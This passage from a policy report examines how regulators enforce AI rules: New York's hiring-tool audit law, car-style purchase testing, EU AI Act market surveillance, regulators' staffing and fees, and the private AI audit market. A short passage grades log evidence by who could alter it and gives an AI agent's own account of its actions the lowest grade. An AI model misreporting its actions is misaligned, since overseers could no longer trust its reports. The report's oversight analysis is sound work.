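The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. A single company may account for several of these, so the number of companies involved may be lower than 17. Still, the difference between the two reviews suggests that the department's staff did not know what to look for. They had seldom asked the city's technology office for help, although it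 had agreed to help them.

The choice of companies was an even bigger problem. All 32 came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit. The department had therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and even a perfect review would have missed every employer that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

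The point about resources is fair. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law. But because the department has hardly looked for violations, its failure to find them is weak evidence of compliance.

The law may also limit what the department can do. Wright and colleagues say the department cannot investigate under it without a complaint. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the Comptroller believes the law allows active enforcement. The department's own review shows that it can at least read public documents without waiting for a complaint, and it could write to employers that have posted nothing to ask why.

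For an employer, the chance of discovery matters more than the size of the fine. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer caught without one pays $500 a day for a year, or $182,500, ignoring the law is cheaper unless the chance of being caught is above 11 per cent. At the maximum penalty, that threshold falls to nearly 4 per cent. There were two complaints in two years, so the actual chance was probably far lower for an employer that had published nothing.

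### A more active department

In January 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put the department under Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect more aggressive investigations and names algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities.

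A settlement with the delivery company DoorDash shows what the department can do when it has data. DoorDash agreed to pay more than $115 million to over 260,000 workers, and more than $16 million in penalties and costs, according to Newsroom America's *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026). The department's new Research and Analytics Division helped lead the investigation. It is also developing software that will let delivery workers send the department their trip and earnings records, so the department can detect underpayment without waiting for a complaint.

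Hiring tools have not yet received the same attention, as far as the public record shows. In May, Levine listed the department's enforcement work in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) and did not include Local Law 144. No fine under that law appears to be public. This could change, because Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

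A bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office would be built around an online complaint portal and would recommend enforcement in response to complaints. This would improve complaint handling, the part of the system least suited to hiring tools.

Connecticut does not require audits, so it avoids the problem of missing ones. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. Notices cost employers less than audits, but applicants still do not know whether the tool is biased, and a regulator still has to find the employers that send no notice.

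### How American regulators check cars

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers themselves certify that each car meets federal safety standards and attach a label saying so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the design before sale. Providers of hiring software have much the same freedom in this respect under the EU AI Act.

NHTSA itself looks for violations. It buys new vehicles, and equipment such as tyres and child seats, on the open market, so manufacturers cannot supply specially prepared examples. It then pays independent laboratories to test them. If a product fails and the manufacturer has no good explanation, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix the fault free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, although most manufacturers start one without being ordered to. Penalties for a related series of violations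 can exceed $130 million.

NHTSA can test only a small share of models against a few standards each year, so it also collects complaints from drivers. Since a scandal over Firestone tyres in 2000, manufacturers have had to send it regular reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and other warning signs.

Even with all three kinds of information, a regulator can miss a deadly fault. In some General Motors cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had received complaints and manufacturer's reports that pointed to the problem, but its staff twice decided against a formal investigation before General Motors began its recalls in 2014. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency did too little to verify manufacturers'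 reports and screen complaints. A purchase test would probably have missed the fault too, because the switch slipped only when something such as a heavy key ring or a driver's knee turned the key.

Purchase testing therefore works best where a written standard defines both the test and the pass mark. New York could use it to find employers that haven't had their tools audited, but not to fail a tool for a low impact ratio, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

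### What a regulator could buy, log or query

| Check on cars | Equivalent for a hiring tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a car from a dealer | Buy a subscription under an ordinary business name and run invented CVs through it | Does not include the employer's own settings and cut-off score |
| Examine records of claims and faults | Require employers to log every score, decision and software version | The employer or vendor controls the log |
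| Test the car on the road | Send matched invented applications to real vacancies | Slow, and may need legal authority |

A subscription would show whether the program ranks applicants, which some employers deny. The regulator would then have to find out who uses it. The web address of an online application form often identifies the software company, but not whether the employer has switched on the scoring. The timing of rejections is another clue. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. It would help if applicants could send such records to the department, as delivery workers will be able to do with their earnings. A pattern of rejections within minutes would be a good reason to ask the employer for its logs.

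Logs are weaker evidence if the company could have changed them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and a log under the provider's control gets 1. A log reaches grade 2 if an outsider holds a digital fingerprint of it, and grade 3 if protected hardware also prevents the company from inventing entries. A city could cheaply move employers from grade 1 to grade 2 by having them file a fingerprint of each month's log and keep the log itself until an inspector asks for it.

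Software could also read every posted audit summary once a week and flag those more than a year old. The Comptroller found that the department did not routinely monitor these dates. To detect changes, the software should compare the full text rather than only its length. In the survey of web addresses that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 294 of the 298 pages that had changed were still exactly the same length.

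None of this identifies an employer that leaves no public trace. To find one, the regulator needs reports from all employers. Those above a certain size could file a yearly statement that lists their screening tools and the weight they give each one, or states that they use none. An employer that filed nothing would be in breach, whether or not it used screening tools. Wright and colleagues recommend two related changes: covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and putting all the audits in one public repository.

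New York City already collects a yearly list of algorithmic tools from its own agencies. The latest list has more tools, from more agencies, than any before it, according to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (2026). But state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Private employers have more reason than agencies to leave things out, because they could be fined for what they disclose.

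Random checks can estimate how many employers do not comply. Suppose 1,000 employers state that they use no screening tool, and inspectors examine 100 of them at random. If 8 statements are false, the best estimate is that about 80 of the 1,000 are false, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 150. This would give the non-compliance rate that the Cornell students could not calculate, and the city could use it to judge whether the problem justifies more inspectors.

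New York State may soon collect some of this information. According to the National Law Review, both houses have passed a bill that would make certain businesses report every year on how AI affects their hiring and workforce decisions, but the governor did not appear to have signed it as of June 25. The reports would go to the state's labour department, so the city would benefit only if the department shared them.

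### Market surveillance under the EU AI Act

European authorities will have stronger powers than New York's. The AI Act builds on a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers products from toys to machinery. Together they allow a market surveillance authority to:

- demand a high-risk system's technical documentation and its training and test data, with remote access where appropriate
- inspect premises without warning
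- obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works
- examine source code, if this is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient
- order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, within 15 working days at most

The authority can remotely carry out unannounced inspections and undercover purchases of AI systems. For example, an official in Dublin could open an ordinary customer account with a hiring-software company and test the product without the company knowing.

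The Act also addresses the problem that undermined Local Law 144. If a provider decides that its system is not high-risk and an authority has good reason to disagree, the authority can evaluate the system and require the provider to comply. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. High-risk systems must also be registered in an EU database, from which authorities can draw a sample.

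But the Act sets no minimum number of tests, so an AI authority could spend all its time answering complaints and still meet its obligations. The EU did set a minimum for cars after the Volkswagen scandal. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with 2 million new registrations has to test 50.

Authorities have barely begun to use these powers. The Act's bans, such as the one on building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since that August. No national authority appears to have published a fine or a withdrawal order under the Act. Some member states were late in naming their authorities, and the high-risk duties do not apply to hiring software until December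 2027. Before then, authorities could open test accounts, prepare sets of invented CVs and agree on which systems to sample first.

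## How many public officials the work needs

Opening test accounts, reading logs and recalculating impact ratios all take staff time. New York City gave its department a hiring-tool law to enforce but no new money, and the department did little enforcing. A government can estimate the time in advance with a simple formula:

- staff = systems × audits per system per year × hours per audit / productive hours per person

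Suppose a country has 2,000 high-risk AI systems and wants its own examiners to audit each one every two years. If an audit takes 400 hours and an examiner has 1,500 working hours a year, after holidays, training and meetings, the country needs:

- 2,000 × 0.5 × 400 / 1,500 ≈ 267 examiners

### Which inputs matter

All four inputs are assumptions. The 1,500 hours is the best supported, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which bills its licence holders by the hour, has used about the same figure. The number of systems is much less certain, and nobody will know it until providers register their systems.

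The hours per audit depend on what the examiner has to do. Most of the tests in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level-one audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At $300 an hour, roughly the NRC's recent rate, that pays for 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The table holds the 2,000 systems and the 1,500 hours constant and varies the other two inputs.

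| Share of systems audited each year | 100 hours per audit | 400 hours | 1,200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 examiners | 27 | 80 |
| 50% | 67 | 267 | 800 |
| 100% | 133 | 533 | 1,600 |

The largest figure is 240 times the smallest, so a claim that a country "needs" 267 examiners mostly reflects a policy choice. Auditing a random 5 per cent of providers each year is enough to estimate how many break the rules. But each provider would then expect an audit only once in 20 years, and few would fear it unless the penalties were severe.

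The 267 examiners also need supervisors, lawyers and technical specialists. One supervisor for every eight examiners, one lawyer for every ten and one specialist for every five would bring the total staff to about 380. These ratios are also assumptions, and are probably low.

The NRC's records suggest that inspectors can be a small share of a regulator's staff. In the 2010s it reported an average of around 6,000 hours of inspection effort a year at each reactor site. At today's roughly 55 sites, that would occupy about 220 full-time inspectors, less than a tenth of the agency's staff. Most of the others review licence applications, write rules, do research, oversee other users of radioactive material or keep the agency running. An AI authority with 267 examiners could need far more than 380 staff in total if it also had to write guidance and build its own tests.

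The same records imply that a country could inspect the most advanced developers as closely as nuclear plants with only 24 examiners, provided it could hire people who understand the models. That would allow 6,000 hours a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Ordinary systems need hundreds of examiners, but a statistician or an experienced product inspector could learn most of the work.

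### What existing bodies have

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had more than 140 staff before its new powers began in August 2026. Over 40 of them, mostly with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the unit's size as 36.

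The table's figures for the AI Office's budget and the UK AI Security Institute's headcount come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025. The figure for the institute's budget comes from the research plans of its parent ministry, DSIT. The figures for the other bodies are approximate.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
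| European AI Office | More than 140 (2026) | €46.5 million, apparently as initial funding | EU budget |
| France: CNIL, the data protection authority | About 300 for all its duties (2024) | About €28 million a year | National budget |
| Netherlands: algorithm unit of the data protection authority | No separate count | €3.6 million planned for 2026 | National budget |
| Spain: AESIA, the AI supervision agency | About 80 planned | No clear figure | National budget |
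| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | National budget |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No official count | Up to $10 million (2024, under its earlier name) | Congress |
| US aviation: the FAA's safety office | About 7,500 (2024) | About $1.7 billion a year | Taxes on air travel, and general taxes |
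| US nuclear power: NRC | About 2,900 (2024) | About $940 million a year | Mostly fees from licence holders |
| US drugs, food and medical devices: FDA | About 19,000 (2024, before large job cuts) | About $7 billion a year | Congress, with nearly half from industry fees |
| US company audits: PCAOB | About 900 (2025) | About $400 million a year | A levy on listed companies and brokers |

The British institute will receive another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This adds 50% to the £240 million in DSIT's plans for the four years to 2029/30.

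The bodies in the table do different kinds of work, so the table doesn't show that Britain supervises AI more seriously than the EU, or that AI needs 7,500 officials because aviation has them. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation and cannot fine anybody. It has more than £15 million in grant funding, some of which pays for other people's research. The AI Office can impose fines, but many of its 140 staff work on other things, such as policy. CNIL's 300 people spend most of their time on ordinary privacy cases, and the FAA's safety staff also oversee pilots, mechanics and airlines.

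Headcounts also leave out people who check compliance without being officials, such as the company engineers who sign findings for the FAA. A regulator that delegates more can therefore have fewer staff even when the country does as much checking.

The national authorities matter most for everyday systems, because the AI Office supervises only certain kinds, such as those whose provider also made the underlying model. The European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities adequate resources. By March 2026 only 8 of the 27 states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). CNIL, which now has duties under the AI Act, complained of "limited resources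 relative to its growing workload" in its annual report, as summarised in MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026).

### Official estimates for new duties

When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its additional duties. These included supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and setting up a testing programme for companies. The Commission planned to move 15 people from other work and add 38. It put the cost at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027, all from the EU budget.

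The 2027 figure works out at about €146,000 per post, so the authority with 380 staff would cost about €56 million a year at that rate. The actual cost would probably be higher, because most of the Commission's new posts are for contract staff on modest pay, and the estimate includes little for the computing power that large-scale testing needs.

Announcements of new posts are easy to count twice. In July, McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. The same month, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement posts to fill during 2027. These are probably mostly the same jobs. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the budget.

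Some critics want a much larger office. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the units for AI safety and compliance alone, according to Transformer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The formula gives a rough way to judge these numbers. The safety unit's 40 people would have about 60,000 productive hours a year. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so the unit could spend about 2,200 hours on each, close to one level-one audit per company per year if the staff did nothing else. With 160 people, it could spend about 8,900 hours on each, more than the NRC spends at a reactor site. Many signatories do not make the most advanced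 models, so the office could do well with fewer than 160 if it concentrated on the six or so companies that matter most. Forty still seems low for a unit that must also develop its own tests and investigate incidents.

California's Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that running a register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The money would pay for a website for enrolment and complaints, staff to run the programme and manage the data, and people to follow up complaints. The estimate was for the July 2025 version of the bill, which would have opened the register two years earlier than the final law does. The agency does not seem to have published a newer figure.

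That version of the bill let the agency charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable administrative costs. If 100 auditors registered, recovering $5 million a year would mean charging each $50,000. A large accountancy firm could easily afford that, but it might put a three-person specialist firm out of business. None of this money would pay for routine inspections of finished audits.

Public bodies that use AI also need staff, because they will be audited too. A separate California bill, AB 1018, would have regulated automated decisions in areas such as housing, health care and jobs. It could have cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. The state university's health system alone expected to pay more than $40 million initially and $24 million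 a year after that for audits, training, administration and changes to its systems. Agencies that dislike a bill have a reason to overestimate its cost, and the state's water board complained that this one might cover Excel workbooks. Even so, a legislature that budgets only for the regulator will miss most of the public cost.

### Why posts stay empty

A funded post may still go unfilled. Transformer found that AI Office salaries range from $55,000 to $120,000, and that staff pay very little tax on them. That is good pay for a university researcher, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The office also offers little job security. Its latest recruits will start on one-year contracts, which it can extend to a total of six years.

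Recruits to the AI Office must be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant around September 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

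Officials may also need a security clearance for work on weapons or cyberattacks. A top-secret clearance in the United States often takes more than six months, and foreign experts, who make up much of the AI workforce, usually cannot get one. Dividing the work reduces the number of officials who need a clearance, because those who check meeting minutes or hiring tools do not need to see classified material.

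The staffing formula doesn't account for posts that sit empty while replacements are hired. If a fifth of the 380 staff leave each year and each takes nine months to replace, an average of 57 posts will be empty, so the authority needs 437 posts to keep 380 people at work. If it could replace people in three months, it would need only 399 posts, and hiring faster would cost much less than funding the other 38.

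Governments have tried several ways to attract technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute pays more than normal civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In the United States, a 2016 law lets the FDA exceed normal federal pay for scientific and technical experts. The UK institute grew to 250 people in about two years, which suggests that such measures work. However, it was hiring researchers to study new models, which may appeal to them more than checking a company's records against a statute.

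*Secondments*, in which an employer lends staff to a government for a fixed period, bring in expertise quickly. The Commission's 2025 estimate included five experts on loan from national governments. Universities can lend people too. Borrowing staff from AI companies is riskier, because an examiner who expects to return to OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with it or harsh with its rivals.

Small countries can also share specialists. One reason the Commission gave for expanding the AI Office's duties was that national governments have difficulty finding such people. The office and the national authorities can both draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. But a shared unit helps only if officials consult it, and New York's consumer department seldom did.

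Officials who leave for the industry take their publicly funded training with them, and may have gone easy on a future employer. A 2016 study of FDA cancer and blood-drug reviewers found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked for or advised drug companies. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against it had, on average, been tougher enforcers than their peers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. A ban on such moves could therefore discourage good applicants without making enforcement stricter. A cooling-off period limited to companies that the official had personally examined would do less damage.

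### Paying for officials with fees

Regulators can also charge the companies they supervise. The best-known case is American drug review. By the early 1990s, companies and patients were complaining about long waits for new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, which now exceed $4 million for an application with clinical data. In return, the agency accepts performance targets. At first it had to complete 90 per cent of standard reviews within 12 months. The FDA used the fees to hire hundreds of reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's audit office.

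The main objection is *capture*, where a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the targets with the industry before each renewal. If the fees lapsed, the agency would have to dismiss reviewers, so it may come to see drug companies as its customers. The industry can also influence what the agency works on. Until 2002, for example, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

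Some evidence suggests that reviewers rushing to meet deadlines missed safety problems. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data, but a larger study by Carpenter's team in 2012 found a similar pattern.

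Tomas Philipson and colleagues, however, estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the reform was to blame for every later safety withdrawal. Both findings can be true, since patients gained from faster reviews on average while some drugs still needed a few more weeks of scrutiny.

Carpenter's results are evidence against rigid deadlines more than against fees, because reviewers paid by taxpayers would face the same temptation in the final weeks before a deadline. An AI regulator could therefore charge fees but pause the review period whenever a company had not supplied the evidence. This matters for the proposed 30-day reviews of new models, which would be far shorter than any drug review.

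Another reason fees would be riskier in AI is that an authority for the most advanced models might have only six companies paying them, while hundreds of drug companies pay the FDA. If one of the six stopped developing such models, a sixth of the budget could disappear, and knowing this would give the companies leverage over the authority. A levy fixed by law would reduce that leverage. The PCAOB's arrangement is even safer, because its money comes mainly from listed companies and not from the audit firms it inspects.

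Funding a regulator from general taxation also has a weakness, as the AI Office's conditional job advertisement shows. Fees do not protect a regulator from politicians either, since a commissioner was dismissed from the NRC, which is funded largely by fees.

The cost would be small for the largest developers. At $300 an hour, 6,000 hours of inspection would cost $1.8 million a year, less than 0.4 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois law covers. Even if AI specialists charged three times that rate, the company could afford the inspections.

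The same method could ruin makers of ordinary systems. A 400-hour audit at that rate costs $120,000, which may be more than a small company earns from its hiring tool in a year. Spreading the cost across all providers would help. If an authority audited a random 5 per cent of 2,000 systems each year and divided the cost equally among all of them, the provider of each system would owe $6,000 a year, whether or not the system was audited.

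## The private audit workforce and its market

A public authority can manage with few examiners of its own if private firms do most of the work. This requires enough competent auditors, at prices the companies they examine can afford.

### Who sells AI audits

Sellers come from several older trades, and each tends to be good at the part of an audit that resembles its previous work.

| Seller | Best at | Usual weakness |
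|---|---|---|
| Accountancy firms, such as KPMG | Tracing decisions through a large company's records; following strict independence rules | Testing how a model behaves |
| Certification companies, such as TÜV Rheinland | Judging management systems and product files against a standard | Questions that no standard covers yet |
| Security testers | Getting past safeguards | Estimating how often ordinary users meet a fault |
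| Specialist non-profits, such as METR | Studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models | Few staff, and access that depends on developers' goodwill |
| Start-ups, such as BABL AI | Bias audits and tests of single applications | Short track records; one client may provide much of their income |

Large and small audit firms also tend to sell different services. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK technology ministry (DSIT), cites research by a group of UK regulators into the firms they oversee and their suppliers. Larger providers tended to examine a system over its whole life and give tailored advice, while smaller ones tended to offer more hands-off audits of governance. An employer that hires a small firm to audit its hiring tool may therefore get a review of its policies when it needed a test of the tool itself.

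AI auditors rarely publish prices, so most public figures are estimates. Many of Singapore's pilot tests took 50 to 100 hours, which would cost $15,000 to $30,000 at $300 an hour. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 20 times as much, mainly because the auditor examines far more than one application.

American listed companies must disclose what they pay their financial auditors, which is why the fees Enron paid were public. AI companies have no general duty to disclose what they pay for audits of their systems. Disclosure would help outsiders spot suspiciously cheap audits, like those in Gujarat.

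### What Britain's figures count

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the UK's AI assurance sector. Frontier counted 524 firms with 12,572 employees and a gross value added of £1.01 billion (the value of what the firms produced minus what they bought from others). To study demand, DSIT also drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

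"Assurance" covers much more than auditing here. It includes advice, training, help with internal procedures, and software for testing AI. Many of the firms also build the technology:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that adopt AI and work on assurance in-house | 33 |

The count leaves out non-profits and universities because they do not sell commercial services.

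DSIT's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many people work for independent sellers. The specialised companies produce £0.36 billion of the total. If each employee produces the sector average of about £80,000, these companies employ about 4,500 people. Specialised companies and AI developers together have 96 per cent of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two to three per firm. Independent sellers would then employ at most about 5,000 people, many of whom give advice or write software. The estimate for diversified firms looks very low if it includes the large accountancy firms, so it may miss people who audit AI only part of the time.

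The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 firms but elsewhere refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining the difference. It also describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market.

The official forecasts differ even more. Frontier Economics estimates in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* that the sector could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about its recent rate. The roadmap's figure is £18.8 billion if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. From 2024, these forecasts require annual growth of about 18 and 30 per cent respectively. Neither forecast covers the number of auditors.

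### The British plan for better auditors

The government identified four barriers to a good third-party market:

- *Quality:* buyers cannot easily tell good services from bad ones. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- *Skills:* firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance.
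- *Information access:* clients hold back data to protect secrets, or do not know what an auditor needs.
- *Innovation:* developers and auditors have few places to work on new methods together, and investors have little reason to pay for them.

It then considered three ways to control quality: supporting certificates or a register for individual auditors, certifying particular processes (such as a method of bias auditing), and relying on accreditation of firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process can also be slow and expensive, and might suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not.

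The same immaturity affects the chosen option, since nobody can test an auditor's competence before deciding what a competent auditor does. The government therefore planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to leave a professional certificate or register for later. It also promised to map what information auditors need, but did not propose requiring companies to provide it, so a company could still refuse to give a well-qualified auditor its training data.

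Progress has been slow. The consortium due to write the code and the framework started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists members including the national standards body, the national accreditor and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

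In September, the code, the framework and the map of information needs were still in progress, according to *One year on* (2026), an event notice from the technology trade association techUK. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to make test results more comparable. The government had promised an £11 million innovation fund that would take applications from spring 2026, but techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

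### Skills, and whether to make auditing a profession

For *Going pro?*, a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, work on standards or train auditors. Interviewees broadly agreed that an audit requires technical, legal and risk-management skills, and that one person is unlikely to have deep expertise in all of them. Some added social science and knowledge of the field in question. A team auditing a hiring tool would need people who can:

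- calculate selection rates and their uncertainty, and test the software
- turn discrimination law into something measurable
- recognise which failures matter most, and where auditing ends and consulting begins
- explain how recruiters actually use the scores, and which groups might suffer
- interview staff and assess whether their accounts fit the records
- explain the statistics to the lawyers and the law to the statisticians

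The last skill is easy to overlook. If the lawyer cannot explain which applicants the law protects, the statistician may calculate the wrong ratio, even if the arithmetic is correct.

The mix of skills also depends on the system. Evaluating a chatbot requires people who can write and vary prompts, while evaluating the most capable models may require experts in biological or chemical weapons. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Research for the British government with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

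Nearly all the interviewees supported some form of certification or accreditation. A credential could help buyers recognise competence and give newcomers a way into the field. Revoking it would also be a way to punish malpractice. Several bodies already offer training, including BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. IAPP, the privacy profession's association, offers a certificate in AI governance.

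The main problem with certifying auditors is that a buyer who cannot judge an auditor may not be able to judge a certificate either. "Some [certifications] just look nice," one interviewee said. Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, in which case a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. The content of a certificate may also go out of date as models change. A general certificate could do harm by persuading its holder they are ready to assess a medical device or a bank's lending model.

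The interviewees also disagreed about who should be in charge, and many suggested their own organisation. The study covered only 15 people, some of whom sell training, so it is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many auditors accept them.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would reduce the risk of overconfidence. The type of examination matters at least as much. An examiner could give candidates a hiring tool with ten planted faults and count how many they find. A buyer would learn much more from that score than from the result of a multiple-choice paper on the EU AI Act. The buyer would still need to ask about the rest of the team, because a certified member could be the only person on it who understands the model.

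### Mandatory audits before there are enough auditors

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows what can happen when a government requires audits faster than auditors can do them. About 200,000 companies supply the department. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements, but the department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet them. The department created CMMC the next year to check compliance, and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about cost and complexity.

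*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes three levels of assessment. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. At the second level, companies whose sensitive information relates to defence need an assessment by an authorised private firm every three years, while others may assess themselves. A government team assesses companies with the most critical information. The private assessments were to become a condition of many contracts from November 10, 2026.

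About six months before that date, 1,042 companies had a Level 2 certificate and roughly 76,600 needed one, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. CyberSheath put the number needing one at 118,000 and said assessors were booking six to nine months ahead. Both companies sell services to contractors and benefit if contractors feel rushed. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100 authorised assessment firms and that experts wanted thousands.

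*CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI Defense, another company that advises contractors, gives a different explanation. It reports that assessors were using only about 8 per cent of their capacity because so few contractors were ready, and that they filled their time with advice and mock assessments. Such low use is hard to reconcile with waits of six to nine months, unless contractors were all asking the same few firms or booking far ahead to give themselves time to prepare.

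Even so, ISI Defense's own figures suggest that there were too few assessors. It puts their capacity at 1,496 assessments, apparently per month. With 76,598 companies on a three-year cycle, the programme would need:

- 76,598 / 36 ≈ 2,128 assessments a month

If every contractor had been ready and every assessor fully booked, the market still could not have kept the certificates up to date.

GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not documented a plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that leaders could issue waivers, but GAO said frequent waivers could undermine the whole programme. In July the department suspended the November requirement and began a 60-day review focused on costs and complexity for small contractors (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). The 110 requirements and the self-assessments remained in force.

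In October, a task force proposed short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). But November 10 passed without the private assessments becoming mandatory. In December, a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the assessments (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

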